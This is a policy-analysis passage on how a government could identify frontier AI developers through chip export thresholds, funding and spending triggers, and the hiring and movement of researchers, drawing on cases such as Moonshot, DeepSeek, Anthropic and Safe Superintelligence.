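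"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation, that many chips would take about 440 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, but only a little over four months for one the size of Moonshot's pre-training run for Kimi K2. INF Tech's reported 2,300 chips would have been at least three times the threshold even if each were only as fast as an H100.

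The rule also adds up chips across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single system. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s at each of five sites. Each site is below the threshold, but training one model across all five would require them to exchange data constantly, which would probably make them linked. But as with cloud customer checks, each site's owner may know only about its own site.

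BIS uses the location of a company's headquarters, so it doesn't have to name Moonshot, DeepSeek or a start-up nobody has noticed. But the rule has low precision. It covers a Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s, even if the carmaker has no interest in frontier models. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which removes one large group of harmless users. It could still miss a capable developer that genuinely moved its headquarters and parent company to another country.

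BIS separately began requiring licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Licensing lets officials see shipments before the chips arrive, but it burdens many legitimate data centres in the five countries.

### The effect on Moonshot

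Moonshot was an obvious target. In July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of acquiring servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Moonshot nor NVIDIA responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report. Kratsios said this conduct broke US export rules. Buying the servers may well have broken them, but the law on renting servers abroad was much less clear at the time. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's own statements about the legality of earlier remote access contestable.

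People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing would increase the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, The Business Times reports. If they are right, Moonshot depends heavily on chips outside China, and an inspector who searched only Chinese data centres would badly underestimate its computing power. But this is a forecast from unnamed people, who may want the rule to look either effective or harmful. It also assumes that Moonshot loses all access, whereas the rule requires licences and gives data centres already serving such companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain them.

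Zhipu, also called Z.AI, had already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source told Reuters that the new rule could delay the model to early 2027 or later, but blamed part of the existing delay on American companies' better defences against distillation. The rule and the defences took effect around the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much each slows Chinese developers.

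### Six companies accused of distillation

American agencies have also named organisations without restricting anything. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accepts distillation as a legitimate technique, but calls these campaigns malicious and says they form the core of the companies' development strategy. It warns American companies and recommends defences, but does not require anybody to stop dealing with the six.

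China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation common practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese firms. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. In an earlier statement about Moonshot, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

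The denial of any distillation is hard to believe. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, many of which openly describe distillation. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. This does not show that distillation explains China's progress. A US official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese companies' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

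The advisory's six names match the reference lists better than the Entity List does:

| Chinese developer | Reference list | On the Entity List, November 2025 | Named in the advisory, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | capability | no | yes |
| DeepSeek | capability | no | yes |
| Moonshot | capability | no | yes |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | training compute | yes | yes |
| Huawei | training compute | yes | no |
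| ByteDance | training compute | no | no |
| MiniMax | neither | no | yes |
| StepFun | neither | no | yes |

The advisory names all three Chinese developers on the capability list and four of the six on either list. Its precision against the combined lists is 67%. The true figure is probably higher, because MiniMax or StepFun may have become capable in the ten months after the capability list ends.

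The advisory would have come far too late to help find unknown developers, though. It dates DeepSeek's campaigns to 2024 at the latest, but appeared 20 months after R1 made the company famous. American AI companies may have seen suspicious use of their models much earlier, and sharing their account records with the government could give it some lead time. Heavy distillation alone would still be poor evidence that an organisation is capable, because university groups that fine-tune other people's models do it too.

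### What carries over to a registry

A domestic registry starts with an advantage over export controls, because developers know their own plans, including how large a model they are training, and which companies they own. A chip exporter has to guess what an unfamiliar foreign buyer will do with its goods, and even a careful exporter will sometimes guess wrong.

Registries can take account of who owns a company, not just its name, as the Affiliates Rule and the November rule do. A registration duty that applied only to the company training a model would leave the same gap as a list without subsidiaries, because a group could move training into a new company. A registry can also require each developer to report its affiliates, with company numbers, so that officials don't have to work out the group's structure themselves. The duty should continue after filing, as it does under the November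 rule when a data centre's customers change, because a company that is far from the frontier may get close to it within a year.

NVIDIA complied with the export rule by selling the A800 and H800, which were nearly as useful as the restricted chips. Any registry with a technical threshold could have the same problem, because AI developers could plan training runs just below it. Officials would therefore need the power to revise the threshold in less than the year that BIS took to revise its rule.

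The headquarters test is much harder to reuse for a registry of domestic developers. It works in export controls because the US has decided to treat Chinese companies as a group, regardless of what each can do. A registry has to separate the few capable companies from thousands of others in the same country, so it needs a trigger based on capability or resources.

The smuggling estimates don't apply well to registration either, because they come from a market where buyers will pay a premium for chips they can't get legally. Registration leaves a developer free to buy chips, so far fewer developers should want to hide. But those that do will be harder to catch in one respect, because an exporter can refuse to ship until it has checked the customer, while a developer that ignores a registry can keep training unless its chip supplier or cloud provider also has a duty to check.

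## Funding, revenue and spending as indicators

Chips and skilled staff are expensive, so financial records can show who could afford to build a frontier model even when nobody can trace the chips. They can also give early warning. Moonshot had reportedly raised more than $1 billion by February 2024, 21 months before it released the model that put it on the capability list. However, money is a less specific indicator than chips, because a company can spend it on anything, while AI chips have few uses.

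### Four amounts that are easy to confuse

Money raised, revenue, research spending and the cost of one training run can be very different amounts for the same developer. For OpenAI, the largest is at least 50 times the smallest, yet the four are often treated as interchangeable signs of a developer's size.

| Measure | OpenAI's figure | Who can check it | When outsiders learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
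| Money raised | $40 billion, in a round from March 2025 | investors and lenders | usually within weeks, sometimes never |
| Revenue | $13.07 billion in 2025 | auditors and tax authorities | months later, from accounts or leaks |
| Research spending | about $9 billion in 2025, for computing alone (projected) | auditors and cloud companies | from accounts or leaks, if at all |
| One training run | roughly $170–790 million for GPT-4.5 | the developer and its cloud company | after the model's release, if at all |

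The funding figure comes from *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025). The revenue figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. The research figure comes from Epoch AI. The cost of GPT-4.5 is calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips and the length of the run, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

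The money a company has raised shows how much it could spend, which may be much more than it has spent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Investors may also pay in stages. OpenAI, for example, was due to get $10 billion of its $40 billion in funding immediately and the rest by the end of the year.

Revenue shows that customers will pay for a product, but the seller may not have built the model behind it. You et al., for example, class Anysphere and Perplexity as companies that build applications on other developers' models. Reliable revenue figures also arrive late. Anthropic first published detailed accounts in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That was 31 months after it released Claude 3 Opus, which is on Epoch AI's list of models above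 10^25 FLOP. Even then, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't vouch for the figures, according to a standard notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Research spending is the best of the four measures of an organisation's ability to build frontier AI, because it includes the experiments, failed attempts and salaries that come before a successful run. It is hard to observe, but a company's suppliers can confirm part of it. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, so Microsoft's billing records would be a good check. Losses are a poor substitute for spending figures because they can include large accounting charges. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a charge for the rising value of notes it had issued, and its operating loss was $693 million.

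The cost of a training run is the weakest indicator of who could carry one out. Thousands of companies could afford $7 million, Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for 10^25 FLOP, but few of them have staff who could use the chips to train a model.

### Laboratories that raise billions before they earn anything

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had no product or revenue when it raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion by the following April. Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, three months before its first product.

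A funding test would flag both laboratories, although neither is on the 2025 reference lists. Counting them as false positives may be unfair, because both had the money and senior researchers to build a frontier model within about a year. A regulator would want to contact them in any case. A revenue test, such as the $500 million one in some state laws, would miss them.

OpenAI would once have failed such a test. It had $28 million in revenue in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, and expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data. Its revenue reached a pace of $1 billion a year in August 2023, five months after GPT-4's release.

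Funding gave more warning in some cases than in others. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and announced Inflection-2, its first model on the training-compute list, five months later. Mistral's total funding passed $1 billion only in June 2024, about six weeks before it released Mistral Large 2.

Testing for wealth alone produces many more false alarms. Apple spent over $34 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year, about as much as OpenAI's total costs, but it is on neither reference list. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. Apple could probably build a frontier model, which makes it a borderline case like Oracle. But a test based on revenue or total research spending would also flag drug companies and carmakers that have no plans to build one.

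### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a narrower financial test. They argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to individual models. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Banks and insurers change their products constantly, so regulators oversee much of what the whole firm does. American regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little once it is on sale.

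Part of the argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep models secure. A developer might also combine a powerful agent that has little knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has a dangerous amount. Rules about each model's properties would not cover these risks.

Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a fine-tuned or combined model counts as new. If the law covered only models with dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

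Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing models on large and varied data with the "express or foreseeable aim" of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as a typical person. They offer this wording only as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a training-compute threshold.

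The reference to plans is the most useful part for finding developers early. A start-up that raises $2 billion in March and budgets $1.2 billion for research by December would be covered immediately, perhaps before it had rented any chips. A test based only on last year's spending would not cover it until January. But outsiders rarely see a private company's budget, so a government gets early warning only if the start-up reports itself.

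A developer might split its spending between several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are near the frontier that such splitting would be obvious. Their argument is convincing for OpenAI or Google but less convincing for an unknown developer, because officials would first have to discover that its companies were under common control.

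### Does $1 billion stay meaningful?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Even if the companies do change more slowly, their budgets do not. OpenAI expected total costs of roughly $545 million in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, so the $1 billion trigger would not have applied to the company that year. In 2025, OpenAI spent $1 billion about every eleven days.

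Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) puts OpenAI's computing bill for 2025 at more than $15 billion, about three times the 2024 figure. One billion dollars was therefore about a fifth of OpenAI's bill in 2024 and less than 7% in 2025. If spending keeps growing at this rate, the $1 billion trigger will cover more and more companies that are well behind the leaders.

A $1 billion threshold can also be too high. Zhipu reported research spending of about 2.2 billion yuan, or $300 million, for 2024, the year it released the model that put it on the training-compute list. Developers close behind the frontier can copy methods that the leaders paid to discover. The threshold could therefore miss a capable follower while flagging a much richer company with a mediocre model.

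Lawmakers could set the threshold as a share of the largest developer's spending. At 5% of OpenAI's spending on research computing, the threshold would have been about $250 million in 2024, low enough to include Zhipu, and $450 million in 2025. However, the 5% figure was chosen with hindsight, and the calculation compares OpenAI's spending on research computing with all of Zhipu's research spending. Like a relative compute threshold, it would also depend on figures that the largest developer may keep secret.

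### Separating AI research from everything else

Apple's accounts give one total for research and development, which includes phones and chips as well as AI. The accounts of specialised AI companies are not much easier to use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that sum for the first half of 2026, but a regulator applying the sample wording would need to know how much was for research and how much for answering customers' questions, and the same chips may be used for both on the same day.

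A developer would need a rule for dividing such costs, and the choice of rule could determine whether the developer was covered. For instance, a company with $1.6 billion of computing costs that uses half its chip-hours for research would count $800 million and stay below the trigger. If it also had to count another 15% of chip-hours that generate training data while serving customers, its total would be $1.04 billion.

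Whether a company is covered by a $1 billion spending threshold also depends on how its purchases are counted. Suppose a company buys $1.5 billion of chips for research and expects them to last five years. If "spent" means cash paid, the company is above $1 billion in the first year and may be below it in the next four. If it means the yearly expense in the accounts, the chips add only $300 million a year, and the company might never reach the threshold. A competitor renting the same chips would not have this choice. Epoch AI records yearly computing expenses and leaves out the upfront cost of building data centres, so its figures follow the second approach.

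The definition of covered research is also open to dispute. A company training a model to drive cars could say that it has no general aim, even if the model learns to read signs, follow spoken instructions and reason about unfamiliar situations. Tax authorities already face similar problems when they decide what counts as research for tax credits. An auditor could apply similar rules, but only after the government had identified the company.

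### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer whose finances misled outsiders. Its technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which many commentators took as the price of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek had calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, which again excluded most of the earlier work.

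The rental price also does not show how much money DeepSeek needed to obtain the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, buying the 2,048 H800s used to train V3 would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the quoted figure, excluding buildings and staff.

SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them for four years would cost another $944 million. It assumed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, a number that others dispute. Even on this high estimate, computing would cost about $640 million a year when spread over the four years. DeepSeek would probably have stayed below the $1 billion trigger even if it had also paid 200 researchers $1 million a year each.

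A search based on funding rounds would also have missed DeepSeek. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer funded it through the release of V3 and R1, so there was no venture-capital round for a database to record. The best early clue was High-Flyer's own spending. By 2021, two years before DeepSeek became a separate company, the fund had spent about 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million) on a cluster of around 10,000 A100 chips. But anyone who noticed might reasonably have assumed the chips were for trading.

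State-backed developers can be just as hard to find. Saudi Aramco, an oil company, paid for Metabrain from its own budget and didn't need investors who specialise in AI. Several Chinese cities give AI companies vouchers for cheap computing, so the companies' own spending understates the resources they use. A government laboratory might not pay market prices for its chips, electricity or staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models well behind the frontier and say they have no very good answer. DeepSeek is a more serious problem for a spending trigger because it was close to the frontier.

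### How reliable the funding data are

Companies that raise money privately in the United States often have to file a short, free document called Form D, which names their directors and gives the amount raised. Lehigh Business' *The Case of the Missing Form D* notes that companies must file within 15 days of the first sale but seem to face little penalty if they don't. Hanley and Yu's *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure* found no Form D for about 58% of some 44,000 venture-capital rounds from 2009 to 2019.

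Some of these companies may have used a legal exemption that does not require the form. Hanley and Yu checked California, where most of the companies and investors were based, and found that the majority had filed neither Form D nor the California notice they examined. Early-stage and high-technology companies were less likely to file, while companies that raised large rounds or had already been in the news were more likely to. The companies without forms therefore tend to be those a government is least likely to know about. AI registries could have the same problem, since many companies avoided even a short, free form when they had something to hide from competitors.

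Commercial databases do better because investors and companies give them information voluntarily. *How well do venture capital databases reflect actual investments?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2002) compared two databases with the contracts for 143 investments. The databases lacked about 15% of the rounds and 20% of the money that investors had committed. Staged payments caused the largest errors. For rounds paid in stages, one database typically recorded 63% more than investors had paid at the start.

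That study is old, and the average investment in it was only $8 million. *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases*, by Retterath and Braun, confirms that larger rounds are more likely to be reported. A $1 billion round would rarely go unreported, but a laboratory's $50 million round might. Coverage also varies by industry and country. *Optimal Embeddedness and Governance in Biotech Venture Capital Syndicates* (2025) cites a library audit that found that the PitchBook database contained more than 90% of biotechnology financings since 2010. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that another database, Crunchbase, omits many rounds and overrepresents American companies. No comparable audit covers frontier AI developers.

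Even in the largest deals, staged payments can make announced sums a poor measure of funding. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as new data centres opened. Epoch AI still lists the deal as under discussion but notes that it has probably been cancelled or put on hold. Counting the full announced sum would have overstated OpenAI's funding by $100 billion.

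Revenue reports contain large errors too. In September 2026 news organisations put OpenAI's annualised revenue at close to $70 billion, but the *Financial Times* later corrected it to $50 billion because the earlier figure included revenue that cloud partners kept. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue and treats their share as a cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Nearly half its revenue comes through those companies. If they kept a fifth of that money, excluding their share would reduce Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 from $16.3 billion to about $14.7 billion. Even published accounts can confuse readers. *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) gives Anthropic's cash as $112.4 billion, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion, perhaps because only one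 of them counted short-term investments.

None of these errors would make a regulator overlook OpenAI or Anthropic, which are far above any likely threshold. They matter for smaller developers, for which the data are thinnest. Epoch AI's dataset on AI companies covered 11 companies by December 2026, with 74 revenue reports and 60 funding rounds but only 14 records of computing expenses. Epoch AI says it has no formal criteria for choosing companies. It prioritises those near the frontier or with large businesses, and it has left out Alibaba, which is on the capability list, because too little information is available. The dataset is useful for following known developers, but it can't show how many unknown ones a spending test would miss.

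## Hiring and movement of researchers as an indicator

A developer with money and chips still needs people who know how to carry out large training runs. Papers contain some of this knowledge, but much of it, such as how to tell whether a run that has started to go wrong will recover, comes from practice and is hard to write down. People take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. If several senior researchers leave a leading laboratory together, it may be a sign that they are starting a new developer, months before it rents any chips or publishes anything.

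Economists call the benefit to a researcher's new employer "learning by hiring". *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records to map moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. In 2022 the top tenth of companies received 73% of the AI workers who moved, up from 56% in 2010. But many of the most central companies in the network were far from the frontier of AI. The American top ten included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, and two consulting firms, Accenture and Capgemini, led the European list.

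Li and colleagues counted any job whose title or description contained an AI term as an AI job, so somebody who forecasts demand for a supermarket could count as much as somebody who trains language models. An indicator based on the number of AI hires would therefore mostly find large employers. Looking only for people who have worked on large training runs would be more precise, but there are few of them and career data are patchy.

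### Profiles, job advertisements and author lists

LinkedIn profiles are the largest source of data on researchers' jobs. Companies such as Revelio Labs copy them regularly and sell the data. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which uses Revelio's data, notes that profiles over-represent technical workers, younger people and larger, more established companies. The better coverage of technical workers is helpful here, but an unknown developer is likely to be a small, new company, and coverage of these is poor. Revelio adjusts its totals for groups with few profiles and for people who are slow to report a new job. This improves the totals but can't identify a researcher who has no profile.

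People also rewrite the descriptions of their old jobs. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, compared copies of American profiles made between 2020 and 2026. They found that 19.2% of users had changed the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it. In the technology industry, the share was nearly one in three. Many added AI terms, so profiles copied in 2026 overstate by about 30% how common AI skills were before ChatGPT. Testing the indicator on past cases with today's profiles will therefore make it look better than it was, because some of the clues were added later. Copies were typically 60 days apart, which delays the warning further.

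Coverage of China is much worse. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that LinkedIn covered less than 40% of the Chinese workforce. In 2023, LinkedIn announced that it would close its last Chinese app. The app had under a million monthly users, compared with 18 million for a local competitor, according to Fortune (2023). Li and colleagues' networks exclude China and include only moves between companies based in the same region, so they wouldn't show a researcher leaving Google for a start-up in Beijing.

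Job advertisements fill part of this gap. CSET used 6.8 million Chinese advertisements to study demand for AI workers because other data were so sparse. Advertisements also reveal plans, since a company that wants an engineer to keep a 10,000-chip cluster running probably has such a cluster or expects to get one. However, OECD's *How well do online job postings match national sources* found that advertisements in large English-speaking countries matched official statistics considerably better by region than by occupation or industry, the categories that a search for AI developers depends on. The best archive of AI laboratories' advertisements, part of Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already well known. A secretive start-up can also hire through personal contacts without advertising.

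Papers name their authors and usually their employers, so analysts can reconstruct careers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. The main difficulty is telling people with the same name apart. She, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* that 100 family names cover around 87% of China's population. Spelling the names in the Latin alphabet makes more of them identical, and in 65,241 Chinese physics papers it reduced 81,177 distinct names to 68,601. OpenAlex lists 19,030 publications under one "author", Xiaohong Chen, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

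Estimates of OpenAlex's error rate vary. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) looked up 900 Chinese scholars and found that 87 had more than one OpenAlex record and 72 had none. Of 900 Americans, 54 had more than one record and 108 had none. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) was more favourable, finding that 96% of the records it checked for 100 machine-learning researchers contained only the researcher's own papers. But those researchers had published at major conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese scientists took part, so the sample was less prone to these errors.

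These mistakes can make a study of careers overstate or understate how much researchers move. If OpenAlex splits a researcher's record when she moves abroad, she looks like two people who each stayed in one country. *The many faces of mobility* (2018) notes that an algorithm of this kind tends to split authors with East Asian names, which makes them seem less mobile than they are. If OpenAlex merges two researchers who share a name but work in different countries, the combined record can show a move that neither of them made.

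### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

The most detailed study of a frontier developer's staff is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025). Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, released between January 2024 and January 2025. They found records for 211 and affiliations for 201. More than half of the 201 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Of the 49 who had ever had an American affiliation, 31 had spent just one year in the US. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added the V3.2 and V4 papers.

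| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Credited on every paper | 31 | 31 |

In the update, 70% of the people who had moved between countries ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the US, and most of them also went back to China. The Hoover Institution concludes that the US fails to keep people it trains, and that China now trains many frontier researchers who never go to the US.

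The second finding matters more to a government trying to find developers. A government that tracked everyone who left an American institution would have missed at least 70% of DeepSeek's authors. Tracking only those who left American AI laboratories would have missed far more, because most of the American affiliations were with universities. Of the 65 American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list, only Google is on either of the 2025 reference lists, and only one author has a recorded affiliation with it. OpenAlex gives Google as that author's employer in 2025, so the author may have joined Google after working on DeepSeek's papers, or may only share a name with a Google employee. OpenAlex can miss jobs that led to no publications, so a few other authors may also have worked at American laboratories.

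A warning system based on researchers' movements doesn't need to detect most of an organisation's staff, since one or two well-known founders might be enough. Looking for well-known founders would also have missed DeepSeek, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, came from a Chinese hedge fund.

The affiliations look unreliable. The list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Some of these affiliations probably belong to other people with the same names as DeepSeek's authors, though a few of the authors may have had unusual careers. The 2025 study also shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the US, although he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and then made his career in Chinese finance.

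The figures for the 31 people credited on every paper are also odd. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had only been at Chinese institutions, compared with 10 of 31 in 2026. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same people. Changes in the database probably explain most of the difference. The finding that about half of DeepSeek's authors never left China is still plausible, but the true share could easily be some way above or below 54%.

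The author lists also include people who are not researchers. The V3 paper credits 30 people for labelling data and 17 for business and compliance.

Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, and could identify its researchers only because DeepSeek's papers named them. The first of those papers came out 11 months before V3, which is a useful lead time. But its contents already showed that DeepSeek was training large language models, so readers didn't need to investigate the authors' careers to find that out.

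### Founders who gave early warning

Anthropic's founding is the best example of departures signalling a new developer. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) reported that its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Five months later, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million to develop large-scale AI systems and was hiring. AI Business (2021) counted at least eleven people from OpenAI at the new company, including the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, its first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in March 2024, 38 months after OpenAI's announcement.

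Three other start-ups on the training-compute list had founders from leading laboratories. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped start Inflection. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and Elon Musk recruited xAI's founding team from DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories. The table also includes two start-ups founded by people from OpenAI that are on neither reference list. The models shown are each company's earliest on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

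| Start-up | Departure or founding becomes known | First funding above $100 million | First model above 10^25 FLOP | Lead time from departure or founding | Lead time from funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | December 2020 | May 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 38 months | 33 months |
| Inflection | March 2022 | May 2022 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 20 months | 18 months |
| Mistral | April 2023 | June 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months | 8 months |
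| xAI | July 2023 | December 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 13 months | 8 months |
| Safe Superintelligence | May 2024 | September 2024 | none on the mid-2025 list | – | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | September 2024 | July 2025 | none on the mid-2025 list | – | – |

The founders' moves gave 10 to 38 months of warning, more than enough for a regulator to make contact. But the founders of the four start-ups that went on to build a large model moved only two to five months before their first large funding round. A regulator that already follows funding would therefore gain a little time by following founders too, and would find few start-ups it would otherwise have missed.

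The alarm for Anthropic came so early that it would have counted as false for about two years. Such an early alarm does little harm if officials respond by writing a letter and checking again later.

Safe Superintelligence is a better example of why founders are worth watching, because it has revealed almost nothing else. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, a month before the company's founding, according to *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024). The company then published no research for two years, and its website long contained little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). In July 2026 it gained access to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). By late August it had raised $7 billion and was rumoured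 to be close to releasing a model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A search of publications would have found nothing in the 27 months between Sutskever's departure and those rumours.

### Start-ups that never built a frontier model

Most departures don't lead to a new frontier developer. By August 2024, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders were still there, according to Fortune (2024). *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* reports that Schulman, one of the founders who had left, went to Anthropic and later to Thinking Machines Lab. An indicator that flagged every job change by a senior researcher would have flagged him twice, the first time for joining a developer that was already well known.

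Counting only new companies gives better precision. At least 11 well-known start-ups founded between 2021 and early 2025 had founders who were senior figures at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Meta. Four of them (Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral and xAI) are on the training-compute list. The other seven (Adept, Character.AI, Essential AI, Reka AI, Sakana AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab) are on neither list. Flagging all 11 would have given a precision of 36%, or 55% if Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab count as capable. The count is rough and omits start-ups that failed quietly, so the true precision is probably lower.

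Regulators should sometimes stop treating a company as a likely frontier developer after its most important people leave. Three start-ups lost such people in 2024, when Amazon hired Adept's leaders, Google hired Character.AI's founders, and Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and much of Inflection's staff.

Some founders want to build something other than today's language models. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded, as an attempt to move away from scaling up the Transformer, the design behind those models. LeCun is among the most senior researchers in the field, but his seniority doesn't make the company likely to release a frontier model within a year.

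*Pathways to AGI* also calls frontier AI development "deeply insular". That should make American start-ups easier to spot, because a handful of employers supply many of the founders. This insularity doesn't help identify DeepSeek, or Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which were already established companies when they formed their AI teams.

### When AI does more of the research

If AI agents can do the work of 50 engineers, a new developer can hire far fewer people. This may already be happening at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. A search based on the number of engineers a company hires would become less reliable first, because a small team with many agents could look like an ordinary software start-up.

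AI might also spread the know-how itself. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) argues that language models can copy practical judgement once passed on only by working together. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) provides some evidence. It used models to draw out the unspoken knowledge behind experts' decisions and pass it on to novices. It is less clear that this would work for large training runs. Developers keep the details of their best runs secret, so a model sold to the public may have had little chance to learn them, and its maker may not want it to teach a competitor.

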